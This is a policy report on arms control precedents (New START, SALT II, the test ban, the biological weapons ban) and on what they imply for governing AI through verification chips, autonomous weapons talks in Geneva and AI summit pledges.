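Neither Russia nor the United States announced a build-up in the months after New START expired. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said in February that Russia would keep to the limits only as long as the United States did not exceed them (CBS News, *Russia says again that it will stick to limits on nuclear weapons*). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, but a senior American official said on 17 February that he knew of no such agreement (RFE/RL, *New START*). In July, Russia's envoy in Geneva said the United States had not yet spoken of adding warheads but was ready to use its spare capacity and to convert some aircraft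 back to carrying nuclear weapons (Mamrov, 2026, *Гатилов*).

The treaty still explains part of this restraint. To meet its limits, the US Navy had disabled four missile tubes on each of its 14 Ohio-class submarines, and reopening them takes time and money. In 2025 Congress set aside $62 million for that work but barred the Navy from committing it before 1 March 2026, a few weeks after the treaty was due to expire. Some of this apparent restraint may therefore be a delay until the tubes can be reopened.

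Americans disagree about whether their government should have accepted Putin's offer. NIPP (2026), a think tank, argued that Russia had stopped implementing the treaty in 2023, so extending it would have bound only the United States. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty, told the Senate that a temporary informal arrangement could still help. Without one, the United States might face China's build-up and a rapid Russian "upload", in which Russia loads extra warheads onto existing missiles, at the same time (Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*). NIPP's argument is strong on inspections, which Russia had abandoned, but weaker on the numerical limits, since the offer depended on both sides' restraint and the United States could have dropped it at any time.

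The larger obstacle is China. DiNanno called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate" in 2026, RFE/RL reported. According to Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, so China has less reason to accept limits. Without a deal, China can keep building, which it seems to like, so it can demand large concessions. President Trump told Fox News that the Chinese wanted the United States to give up 2,000 weapons in return for stopping their buildup.

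The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement included no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The agreement added little, because, according to the Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), the three countries had been discussing nuclear matters with Britain and France since 2010.

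On 5 December Lavrov said that returning to the old arrangements would hardly be useful. He argued that if the United States wants China included, Russia cannot ignore the arsenals of Britain and France, which are American allies. Each country added to the talks is another that can block an agreement.

### SALT II

President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed SALT II in June 1979. It limited each side to 2,400 long-range missiles and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981, with lower limits on missiles that carry several warheads. The treaty needed the approval of two thirds of the US Senate, but after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside, and the Senate never voted on it.

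The United States and the Soviet Union observed most of SALT II for about seven and a half years, although the treaty never took effect. The 1972 agreement that froze their missile launchers had expired in 1977, leaving no legal limit on their long-range nuclear weapons, but both governments said they would respect SALT II as long as the other did. Ronald Reagan, who had attacked the treaty as a candidate, continued this policy as president until May 1986, when he abandoned it, citing Soviet violations. That November, the US Air Force exceeded one of the treaty's limits by fitting cruise missiles to one more B-52 bomber. Even if SALT II had taken effect, it would have expired 11 months earlier.

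Two decisions about old submarines help to separate the effect of the unratified SALT II treaty from that of self-interest. In 1985 a new submarine was about to take the United States over the treaty's limit on multiple-warhead missiles, and Reagan had an older one dismantled to make room. The Navy would otherwise have had both, so the treaty clearly made a difference. A year later Reagan retired two more old submarines, explaining that refuelling them would cost too much. That also kept the country under the limit for a while, so staying under the limit is not enough to show that the treaty caused a decision.

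The Soviet Union also observed SALT II only in part. It had about 2,500 missiles and bombers in 1979 and would have had to scrap about 250 if the treaty had been ratified, but never did. The unratified treaty did keep the Soviet total from growing much.

### The test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it, so any one of them can block it. Nine ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed the treaty but have not ratified it, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.

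Because the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests has not taken effect, older and weaker law still applies on paper. A 1963 treaty bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and a 1974 treaty limits American and Russian underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Countries that have signed the 1996 treaty also have a duty not to defeat its purpose until they make clear that they will not join.

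Governments have nearly stopped testing nuclear weapons. Before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, they set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions, more than half of them American, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Since the treaty opened for signature, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested, India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea six times between 2006 and 2017. The treaty now has 188 signatories, and none is openly violating it.

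Countries that wanted to test had good reason not to sign, so that record is weaker evidence that signing matters than it looks. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992, years before the treaty existed. The United States also has more test data than anyone else and uses computer simulations to maintain its weapons, so a return to testing would probably help its rivals more. The treaty's influence is easier to see in France and China, which both hurried through a last series of tests and finished in 1996, just before signing.

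The moratorium on nuclear testing is now under strain because countries cannot fully observe each other. The United States alleges that China secretly carried out a very small nuclear test in June 2020. The test ban treaty's global network of sensors works better than its negotiators expected, but its data on the 2020 event are inconclusive. Trump has threatened to resume testing "on an equal basis", and Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* describes growing pressure in Washington to expand the American arsenal. Short-notice inspections of the site would be the best way to settle the dispute, which could end the moratorium, but they are unavailable because the failure to ratify the treaty has kept it from taking effect.

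Governments are looking for substitutes for arms control limits that have expired or never took effect. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment that used ordinary explosives to imitate a nuclear test in an underground cavity, which muffles the shock. The experiment was meant to help analysts recognise such tests. The United States is also pressing China to allow reciprocal visits to nuclear sites (Atwood and Winkie, 2026, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*).

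The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty was stuck in the Senate for years amid arguments over Soviet cheating, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*. In 1988 American scientists measured an explosion at the Soviet test site, and Soviet scientists measured one in Nevada. The treaty entered into force two years later, helped by both the experiment and the thaw between the two governments.

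### The ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would have required them to declare relevant laboratories and factories and admit international visitors. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that inspections would miss cheaters, because a vaccine factory can also grow weapons agents, and would expose the secrets of American drug companies and biodefence laboratories. Because the negotiators worked by consensus, the talks collapsed.

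After talks on adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention failed, the original ban stayed in force without them, as it has for the 25 years since. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, about American support for laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council rejected its proposal for an investigation.

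The early history of the ban on biological weapons shows that a treaty may do little by itself. The United States had renounced these weapons in 1969, largely because it had nuclear weapons and did not want cheap weapons of mass destruction to spread. The Soviet Union joined the ban and then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, an anthrax leak from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 64 people, and Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth in 1992. The United States still assesses that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes, which Russia denies.

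The United States gave up biological weapons out of self-interest before the ban existed, and the Soviet Union made them despite the ban. The ban may have done more to restrain smaller countries, for which getting caught would be damaging and the weapons of doubtful use. That is hard to test, because nobody knows which of them would have built such weapons without the ban.

### When restraint outlasts an agreement

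A simple calculation shows why it matters that each side can observe the other. Suppose two countries each gain 3 units a year while both keep to an arms limit, and 1 unit a year if both race. A country that cheats in secret gains 5 units a year until the other notices, and then both race permanently. If each country values a gain next year at 90% of the same gain this year, cheating is worthwhile only if it stays hidden for at least seven years.

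If secret cheating brings 9 a year instead of 5, it becomes worthwhile after only three years. Faster detection can make up for a larger temporary advantage. But if a cheater can build a lasting lead worth 4 a year even after discovery, cheating is worthwhile however quickly the other side detects it, unless the other side can stop it before the lead exists.

If the rules can be restored later, a cheater can expect the arms race to end, which makes the punishment milder and slightly encourages cheating. But it also means that a false alarm or a quarrel doesn't have to end restraint for good. The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I, which cut their arsenals substantially, in 1991, less than five years after SALT II's limits ended. Negotiators sometimes arrange a return to old rules in advance, through snapback clauses.

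| Agreement | Can each side observe the other? | What would cheating gain? | Can the limits return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START | Missiles and bombers, yes. Warheads on each missile, no | Little, since both can already destroy each other | Yes, crews can take warheads off missiles |
| SALT II | Mostly, by satellite | Little, for the same reason | Yes, and they did in 1991 |
| Test ban | Yes, except for very small explosions | Little for countries with many past tests, more for others | Yes, but a country keeps what it learned |
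| Biological weapons protocol | Hardly at all | Unclear, but the Soviet Union thought it worthwhile | A country can close its factories but keeps the knowledge |

The cases fit the three conditions fairly well. Restraint was strongest where each side could monitor the other with satellites and seismographs. Cheating was largest in biology, where those tools could not detect it. Trump exaggerated when he told Fox News that a country needs only "about ten" nuclear weapons, but his remark illustrates why another hundred warheads add so little to an arsenal of thousands.

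Four cases are too few to prove a rule, though, and New START's limits had been gone for only ten months by December 2026. Fear of a costly arms race or of what allies would think may matter as much as any of the three conditions.

### Why AI may be harder

Dasdan (2026) argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that AI development is a coordination failure. Each of many independent actors does better by racing, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if all held back, and enforcement is difficult. When rivals interact repeatedly, restraint can survive if they are patient and can detect and punish cheating well enough. However, Dasdan rates AI as less favourable for coordination than the successful nuclear, biological and chemical agreements on most of eight dimensions.

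Dasdan also scores several problems on a "Tragedy Index". Governing transformative breakthroughs in AI ranks as the hardest, ahead of climate change, nuclear weapons and bank runs. Dasdan calls the index heuristic. He used a computer to check the paper's proofs and the index's arithmetic, but it could not check the judgements behind the scores.

The paper's main illustration is the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides rapidly expanded their production and use of drones despite international talks on governing such weapons. Governments are especially unlikely to show restraint during a war, so this is weak evidence of how the same governments would behave in peacetime. The successes Dasdan compares AI with were also less complete than they seem, as the Soviet biological weapons programme shows.

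Even so, AI looks worse on each of the three conditions. Satellites can find a large data centre, and its demand for power is hard to hide. But as with vaccine factories, the same equipment serves permitted and forbidden purposes, so an outsider can't easily tell whether the chips are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Similarly, without inspections under New START, each side could count missiles but not the warheads on them. Improved training methods are even harder to detect, because a few researchers can develop them on a small number of chips.

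The gain from cheating is the most uncertain part. An extra missile does little for a country that already has hundreds, while a country that secretly built a much more capable AI might use it to improve its weapons, its economy and its next AI system. If that lead grew over time, it would be a permanent advantage that even fast detection could not offset. If rivals could catch up within months by copying methods or stealing the model, AI would be more like the nuclear cases. The case for secret cheating depends heavily on which of these is true, and nobody knows yet.

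The rules could be only partly restored. A government can halt a training run and resume it later, so a pause that breaks down could start again. But nobody can recall a model once its weights, the numbers that make it work, have been published or stolen, and researchers don't forget methods they have learned. A late agreement could stop further progress but could hardly return everyone to an earlier level of AI capability.

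The number of parties would make an AI agreement harder to maintain. SALT II needed two governments to watch each other, while an AI agreement would need at least the United States and China, and their companies, to hold back. Each new developer elsewhere would give them another reason to abandon the limits.

Dasdan's conclusion assumes that racing is the best choice whatever others do. A government that fears losing control of its own AI might prefer to hold back if it is confident that others will too. Dasdan recognises this possibility in arms races generally. Governments in that situation need reassurance more than punishment, so being able to check on each other might be enough.

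### Verification built into chips

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a way to check compliance with limits on AI training. Each powerful AI chip would contain a second, tamper-resistant processor that can prove to outsiders what the chip has done and restrict what it does next. A country could then show that it had kept to a limit without letting inspectors read its data or copy its models. That would help with the problem American officials raised about biological inspections in 2001, that checking a facility can expose its secrets.

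The rivals would have to trust the processors first. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs could each build a processor for every device, and the device would shut down if its two processors disagreed. An international body would oversee production, keep a register of chip factories and data centres, and test a random sample of finished chips in detail. If it tested one device in a thousand, it would have a 63% chance of catching at least one from a batch of 1,000 tampered devices. Intelligence agencies would look for secret factories and stockpiles, much as they look for secret nuclear programmes.

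These checks work best against large-scale cheating, such as breaking the limits on training a frontier model, which would take many compromised chips. Misusing an existing model might take only a few, and stealing a model might take a single device. If 100 chips are compromised, the same random testing has less than a 10% chance of finding any.

Aarne and Petrie conclude that agreements based on such chips could be stable under reasonable assumptions, though their model gives each country only two choices and allows only two outcomes. In the calculation above, the chips would shorten the time that cheating can stay hidden, and chips that can block forbidden work might stop a cheater before it gained a lasting lead. Aarne and Petrie also envisage a baseline set of rules that the chips would enforce if governments couldn't agree on new ones.

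The proposal deals better with how an agreement could last than with how governments would reach one. They would need to agree on the design, the oversight of factories and what to do with the powerful chips already in use, which lack the extra processor. A government that prefers no limits can block agreement, as the United States blocked the biological weapons protocol.

Governments can test verification tools without waiting for a treaty, however. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists tried out their instruments at each other's test sites while the Senate was still holding up the treaty they were meant to verify. Two countries could run a similar trial on a few racks of AI chips, with each trying to fool the other's processors.

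## Autonomous weapons talks that one country can block

Governments in Geneva are discussing autonomous weapons, which can identify, select and attack a target without a person intervening. They decide by consensus, so one country can block an agreement, as one did in 2001 when talks on inspecting biological laboratories collapsed. In November 2026, after more than a decade of meetings on autonomous weapons, the governments agreed to continue for another two years but did not agree on whether the result will be binding.

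### The convention and its expert group

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which governments adopted in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike civilians and soldiers alike. The convention has 128 parties and is mainly a framework. Its specific rules are in five protocols, which cover undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind by wars. The parties adopted the last protocol in 2003.

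Any party can block a decision, including one on procedure. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office argues that consensus began as an aspiration and gradually became a requirement (reported in Løvold 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons*). Løvold's newsletter, which followed the 2026 talks closely, belongs to Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty.

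Experts met informally on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016, when the parties created a formal Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Any party can join the group's meetings, so any country that can block a decision under the convention can also block one in the group. The group's mandates are temporary, and the parties must agree on each new one. The 2021 mandate was to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations (2022)). The next mandate, which ran from 2023 to 2026, was to formulate elements of an "instrument", a word that covers both treaties and non-binding documents.

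The group met for 30 days under that last mandate and adopted a report by consensus in September 2026. The report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and affirms that international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) applies to such weapons. It also calls for control and human judgement in their use, and lists ways to reduce risks and hold people responsible.

Its definition depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. According to the United Nations transcript of the closing session, the chair explained that the definition excludes a weapon sent against a specific group of targets that soldiers have picked, such as a particular enemy formation. If soldiers specify only a category, such as tanks, and the weapon finds its own targets within that category, the definition covers it.

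The report was easier to accept because it committed governments to little. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations, and said the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. Austria, which wants a treaty, complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs had been removed. Both statements are in United Nations transcripts, Austria's in *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

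### The November 2026 conference

The convention's Seventh Review Conference, from 16 to 20 November, had to decide what the expert group would do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a new protocol within a year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on the subject, offered a slower version (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. Russia had said in September that the group should remain a forum for discussion.

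| Proposal | Task | Timetable | Would the result be binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries | Negotiate a protocol | 25 days of talks, draft in 2027 | Yes |
| Peru's ambassador | Negotiate a protocol | 30 days of talks, draft by 2028 | Yes |
| United States | Discuss guidelines | Five more years | No |
| Russia | Continue discussions | None given | No |
| Final decision | Elaborate an instrument | Report in 2028 | Undecided |

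The Europeans were divided. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" without insisting that it be binding. Two EU diplomats quoted by Politico said Britain resisted binding rules, as did Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey.

Russia first contested the rules for observers. The EU has attended the convention's meetings as an observer since 1995 and has often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day, and wanted the whole segment to stop if any party complained that a speaker was being political. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. Because of the dispute, two annual meetings in the week before the conference, on mines and on explosive remnants of war, ended without an agenda.

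On the Monday of the conference, Russia blocked the agenda there too. The other delegations got around this by talking informally and privately, without the observers. They produced a decision on autonomous weapons but did not finish the general review of the convention, which was the conference's formal purpose.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal for a protocol became weaker over the last two days of the talks. By Thursday evening its main terms were in square brackets, which mark wording that delegations have not agreed on. On Friday the proposal became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". Under the text at about two on Saturday morning, governments would still "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions.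 Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and both were gone by half past three. Negotiators announced the deal an hour later.

The decision directs the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and report in 2028. The parties have left open whether the instrument will be a protocol or a non-binding text, and any one of them can block that later decision too.

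### Why the supporters of a treaty settled

If the conference had adopted nothing, the law on autonomous weapons would be the same as it is now, but the expert group would have had no mandate to meet. The parties could have tried again at their next annual meeting, under the same consensus rule.

This default was worse for the supporters of a treaty than for its opponents. A government that wants to develop autonomous weapons can do so whether or not talks continue, so it loses nothing from delay. If the talks had ended, supporters would have lost the only forum in which they had a text and the attention of the major military powers. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the countries seeking rules softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. The resulting deal doesn't require any government to change what it does with its weapons.

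Opponents also had something to lose, which is probably why they accepted a mandate. Russia told the September meeting that discussing these weapons in other forums would be "counterproductive", and the United States asked delegations to prioritize talks under the convention. Both have a veto there that they might not have in another forum. Accepting a mandate that commits them to nothing keeps the subject in Geneva.

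Whether the supporters were right to accept the mandate depends on the chance of a protocol and on how much two years of delay would reduce the value of leaving, both of which are guesses. Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose a supporter values a binding protocol that includes the United States and Russia at 10, a treaty made elsewhere without them at 4, and no treaty at 0. If the conference fails and there is an even chance that an outside treaty follows, failure is worth 2. Accepting the mandate brings a small chance of the protocol. Without the protocol, supporters can still go elsewhere in 2028, but suppose that is worth only 1.6 because more armies will rely on the weapons by then. Accepting is then better if the chance of a protocol is above about 5%. If the delay cuts the value of leaving to 1, the chance has to be above about 11%.

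Løvold thinks that states serious about protecting people from these weapons will now have to go elsewhere, which makes sense for someone who thinks a protocol has almost no chance or that waiting would do great harm. The calculation also leaves out that the mandate may make leaving harder, because until 2028 any government reluctant to join a separate process can say that the expert group should finish first.

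### The case that the mandate is progress

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, defended the result as a "significant step forward", Jurist reported. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but said the glass could be seen as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

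The successive mandates give some support to this view. The group had to consider "possible measures" in 2021, then elements of an instrument in 2023, and now has to write the instrument by a fixed date. It also starts from a definition that the United States, Russia and China all accepted, after years in which governments could not agree on what they were discussing. Support for negotiations has grown. According to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, 42 states said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft (Stop Killer Robots, 2025), and there were more than 70 by August 2026 (Stop Killer Robots, 2026).

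The convention's history suggests that the wording of a mandate matters less than the fight over it would imply. In 2002 the parties agreed to negotiate an "instrument" on explosive remnants of war, without saying that it would be binding, and a year later they adopted it as a protocol. In 2007 they agreed to "negotiate a proposal" on cluster munitions, and four years of talks produced no agreement. The major military powers were willing to accept a protocol on explosive remnants, but they could not agree with other parties on how strict one on cluster munitions should be.

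This also weakens the optimistic view. The 2002 mandate left open whether the instrument would be binding, but no major power was determined to prevent that. In 2026 Russia rejected even the word "negotiate", and the United States wanted guidelines. An agreed definition will save drafters some time but do little to change what those two governments want.

### What governs these weapons until 2028

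International humanitarian law is still the main constraint. Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians, take feasible precautions, and not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A commander already breaks this law by releasing a drone that cannot tell a soldier from a farmer where both are present.

Russia argues that this law is sufficient and that autonomous weapons can even reduce harm to civilians. They may do so, since machines don't panic or seek revenge, and the rules do adapt to new weapons. But the rules were written for people making judgements about particular attacks. If a commander launches a system that chooses targets over several hours and a wide area, it is unclear how much the commander must know in advance about each strike, or who is criminally responsible for a mistake that nobody intended. The September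 report requires human judgement and control, but Turkey said it understood those words to add nothing to existing law.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon would break international law before they use it. The United States, Israel, India and Turkey are not parties, although the US military conducts such reviews under its own rules. Only a minority of countries are known to have a regular procedure for them. Governments judge their own weapons and rarely publish the results. The reviews are harder for systems whose software changes, because a weapon that passed may behave differently after an update. The expert group could not agree on when a modified system needs a new review.

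National policies add more, though governments can change them without asking anyone abroad:

- **United States.** The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, in its 2023 version, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive this step in an urgent military need. Some defensive systems that a person supervises are exempt. The directive doesn't ban any type of autonomous weapon.
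- **Britain.** Its 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets, and says the country does not intend to develop fully autonomous ones.
- **France.** It rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons but allows systems that make some decisions themselves within limits that a commander sets.
- **China.** It has supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but has described them so narrowly that the ban would catch almost nothing. In its papers to the expert group, an unacceptable weapon is one that, among other things, nobody can stop once it has started.
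- **Russia.** It accepts that humans should keep control, but says each state should decide how.

All five governments say humans matter, but none has accepted an international check on what that means. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, a month before the conference. Campaigners say that armies in a few conflicts have already used drones that can strike independently, though not yet on a large scale.

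### Landmines, cluster munitions and the arms trade

Governments frustrated by the convention have twice gone outside it to make a treaty of their own. In May 1996 its parties tightened the rules on anti-personnel mines but did not ban them. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited other governments to return to Ottawa in just over a year to sign a ban. They wrote it in Oslo in September 1997, at a conference that could adopt a text by a two-thirds vote. Because the United States had no veto there, it could not get the exceptions it asked for, including one for mines in Korea, and it stayed out of the treaty.

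The mine ban opened with 122 signatures in December 1997 and took effect in 1999. About 160 countries now belong to it, but the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and both Koreas never joined. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and legal trade in them has almost stopped. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, though clearance and the end of several wars also helped.

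The mine ban treaty seems to have influenced some countries that did not sign it. The United States has barely used anti-personnel mines since 1991. But Russia has laid huge numbers in Ukraine, and the United States gave mines to Ukraine, a member, in 2024. Casualties rose above 6,000 that year. Five members that border Russia or its ally Belarus (Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) withdrew in 2025 and early 2026.

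The treaty banning cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, came about in a similar way. When the convention's 2006 review conference failed to agree on negotiating a ban, Norway started separate talks. The resulting treaty opened for signature in December 2008, when 94 states signed it. It now has about 110 members, which have destroyed all their declared stockpiles, nearly 1.5 million munitions. The last American manufacturer of cluster munitions stopped making them in 2016, partly because demand had fallen. The United States, Russia and Ukraine are not members. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023.

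The cluster munitions treaty also changed the talks its members had left. In 2011 the United States and others proposed a protocol to the older convention that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. About 50 countries rejected it as a step backwards. They might have welcomed such a protocol in 2006, but by 2011 they had a stronger rule, so they could let the talks fail.

At a UN conference in March 2013 that required consensus, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty, which sets conditions for exporting weapons. Its supporters took the finished text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3. China joined in 2020. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Russia did not sign. The treaty's history suggests that if one country blocks an autonomous weapons text written under the new mandate, supporters could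 still get it adopted elsewhere.

A separate treaty on autonomous weapons might have less effect than the bans on mines and cluster munitions. Those weapons had visible victims, most of them civilians, and many armies had decided they could manage without them. Autonomy is becoming more useful because jamming cuts a drone's radio link to its pilot, and a drone that can finish an attack alone is harder to stop. Inspectors can also count mines and watch a government destroy them, whereas the difference between a piloted drone and an autonomous one may be a software update.

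Even so, a treaty negotiated outside the convention would bind the states that joined it, give companies and banks a reason to avoid some work, and leave the convention in place for everyone else. The United States, Russia, China and India, for example, all accept the convention's 1996 rules on mines although they reject the mine ban. But the countries most likely to use autonomous weapons would have no part in writing the new rules.

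### What the General Assembly votes imply

The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. No country can veto its resolutions on the subject, but they are not binding. In December 2025 it adopted *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. That resolution asked the convention's parties to finish their draft elements "with a view to future negotiations". The 2026 version asked them to "advance to negotiations". It passed the Assembly's disarmament committee on 29 October by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions, compared with 156 votes in favour at the same stage a year earlier. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against. The United States had voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions.

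Supporters have far more votes than they would need to open negotiations through the Assembly, even if a two-thirds majority were required. But the resolution asks the convention's parties to negotiate, so voting for it doesn't commit a government to supporting talks elsewhere. In September, South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, still warned against moving the talks outside the convention, and India and South Korea warned against creating parallel rules. A government can easily support the resolution and then oppose any process that Russia and the United States would boycott.

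The number of states that want binding rules is a better guide to the likely size of an outside treaty. Midway through the review conference, the campaign's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states that supported such rules or were open to negotiating them. A campaign has reasons to count generously, and a state open to negotiations may not be ready to sign. But about as many states signed the cluster munitions treaty on its first day, so a treaty without the major powers looks feasible.

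Supporters of a parallel process don't yet have a government prepared to host it. Canada and Norway both set a date and invited others before they knew who would come. The head of the Norwegian Red Cross, Grete Herlofson, urged Norway and other countries in November to prepare a parallel process. Having that option would also matter inside the convention, but only if Russia and the United States believed that its supporters would use it. Panama has suggested looking at Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of the parties can call a conference on a new protocol. But the conference would have to adopt the protocol by consensus, as governments did with the original convention.

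## AI summits and company pledges without enforcement

The November decision on autonomous weapons does not bind anyone yet, but governments made it in a forum that can adopt treaties. AI summits and companies have no such power. A government that breaks a summit promise, or a company that breaks a public safety pledge, faces little penalty beyond embarrassment.

A party will usually keep an unenforced promise only if it loses less by keeping it than it would from the embarrassment of breaking it. Suppose a company loses 1 by publishing a safety policy, 20 by holding back a profitable model for six months, and 3 in bad press and lost recruits by breaking a public promise. The company will publish the policy but won't hold back the model, whatever it promised, and its rivals can work this out in advance. A promise will affect behavior only if keeping it means losing less than 3. The outcome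 with a deal is therefore close to the outcome without one, so it matters little to the parties whether talks succeed.

The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made a similar argument about treaties in 1996. They thought governments comply with most treaties partly because most treaties require little more than governments would have done anyway. High compliance is therefore weak evidence that a pledge matters. An action that someone would not have taken without the pledge is better evidence.

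The argument doesn't apply to every promise. If the parties want the same thing, they may only need to agree on how to do it, and then no one is tempted to cheat. A legislature or court may also enforce a promise later.

### Four summits

Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They resolved to identify shared risks, build their own national policies and meet again in 2024. A government could agree to the declaration and still have no AI policy a year later.

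The Seoul summit followed in May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to a short declaration, published by the Australian government as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). According to the law firm Freshfields, ministers from 27 countries and the EU, without China, then went further and set out to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, such as a model's ability to help people acquire chemical or biological weapons. They aimed to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

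Governments adopted no thresholds at the 2025 Paris summit. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports 58 signatures on a declaration calling for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. China and India signed, but the United States and Britain did not.

All four countries and Russia endorsed the text of the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. The Indian government's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses the word "risk". Its endorsers took note of a voluntary charter on access to AI, a voluntary platform for sharing successful uses, and several similar voluntary initiatives.

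| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | Who did not | What they agreed to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | – | Identify shared risks, build national policies, meet again |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | China | Cooperate on safety; develop shared risk thresholds before Paris |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 signatories | United States, Britain | Hold a global dialogue, widen access to AI |
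| New Delhi, February 2026 | 91 countries and organisations | – | Take note of voluntary platforms and principles |

None of the summit texts had legal force, but their subject changed. At Bletchley governments mainly discussed dangerous models, while in New Delhi they discussed skills, energy and access to computing. The later agenda was probably an improvement for the many poorer countries that were not represented at Bletchley, but it was a retreat for anyone who hoped the summits would lead to limits on dangerous models.

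### What refusing to sign changed

The British government said the Paris declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security. In a speech at the summit, the American vice president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation. Neither country seems to have faced consequences for refusing to sign. Other governments did not exclude them from later meetings, and a year later both endorsed the New Delhi text.

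Signing a summit declaration changed about as little. The Paris signatories urged each other to avoid "market concentration", but none had to break up a company or block a merger. The ministers who had aimed for shared thresholds in Seoul missed their target date without consequences, and each AI company kept choosing its own thresholds.

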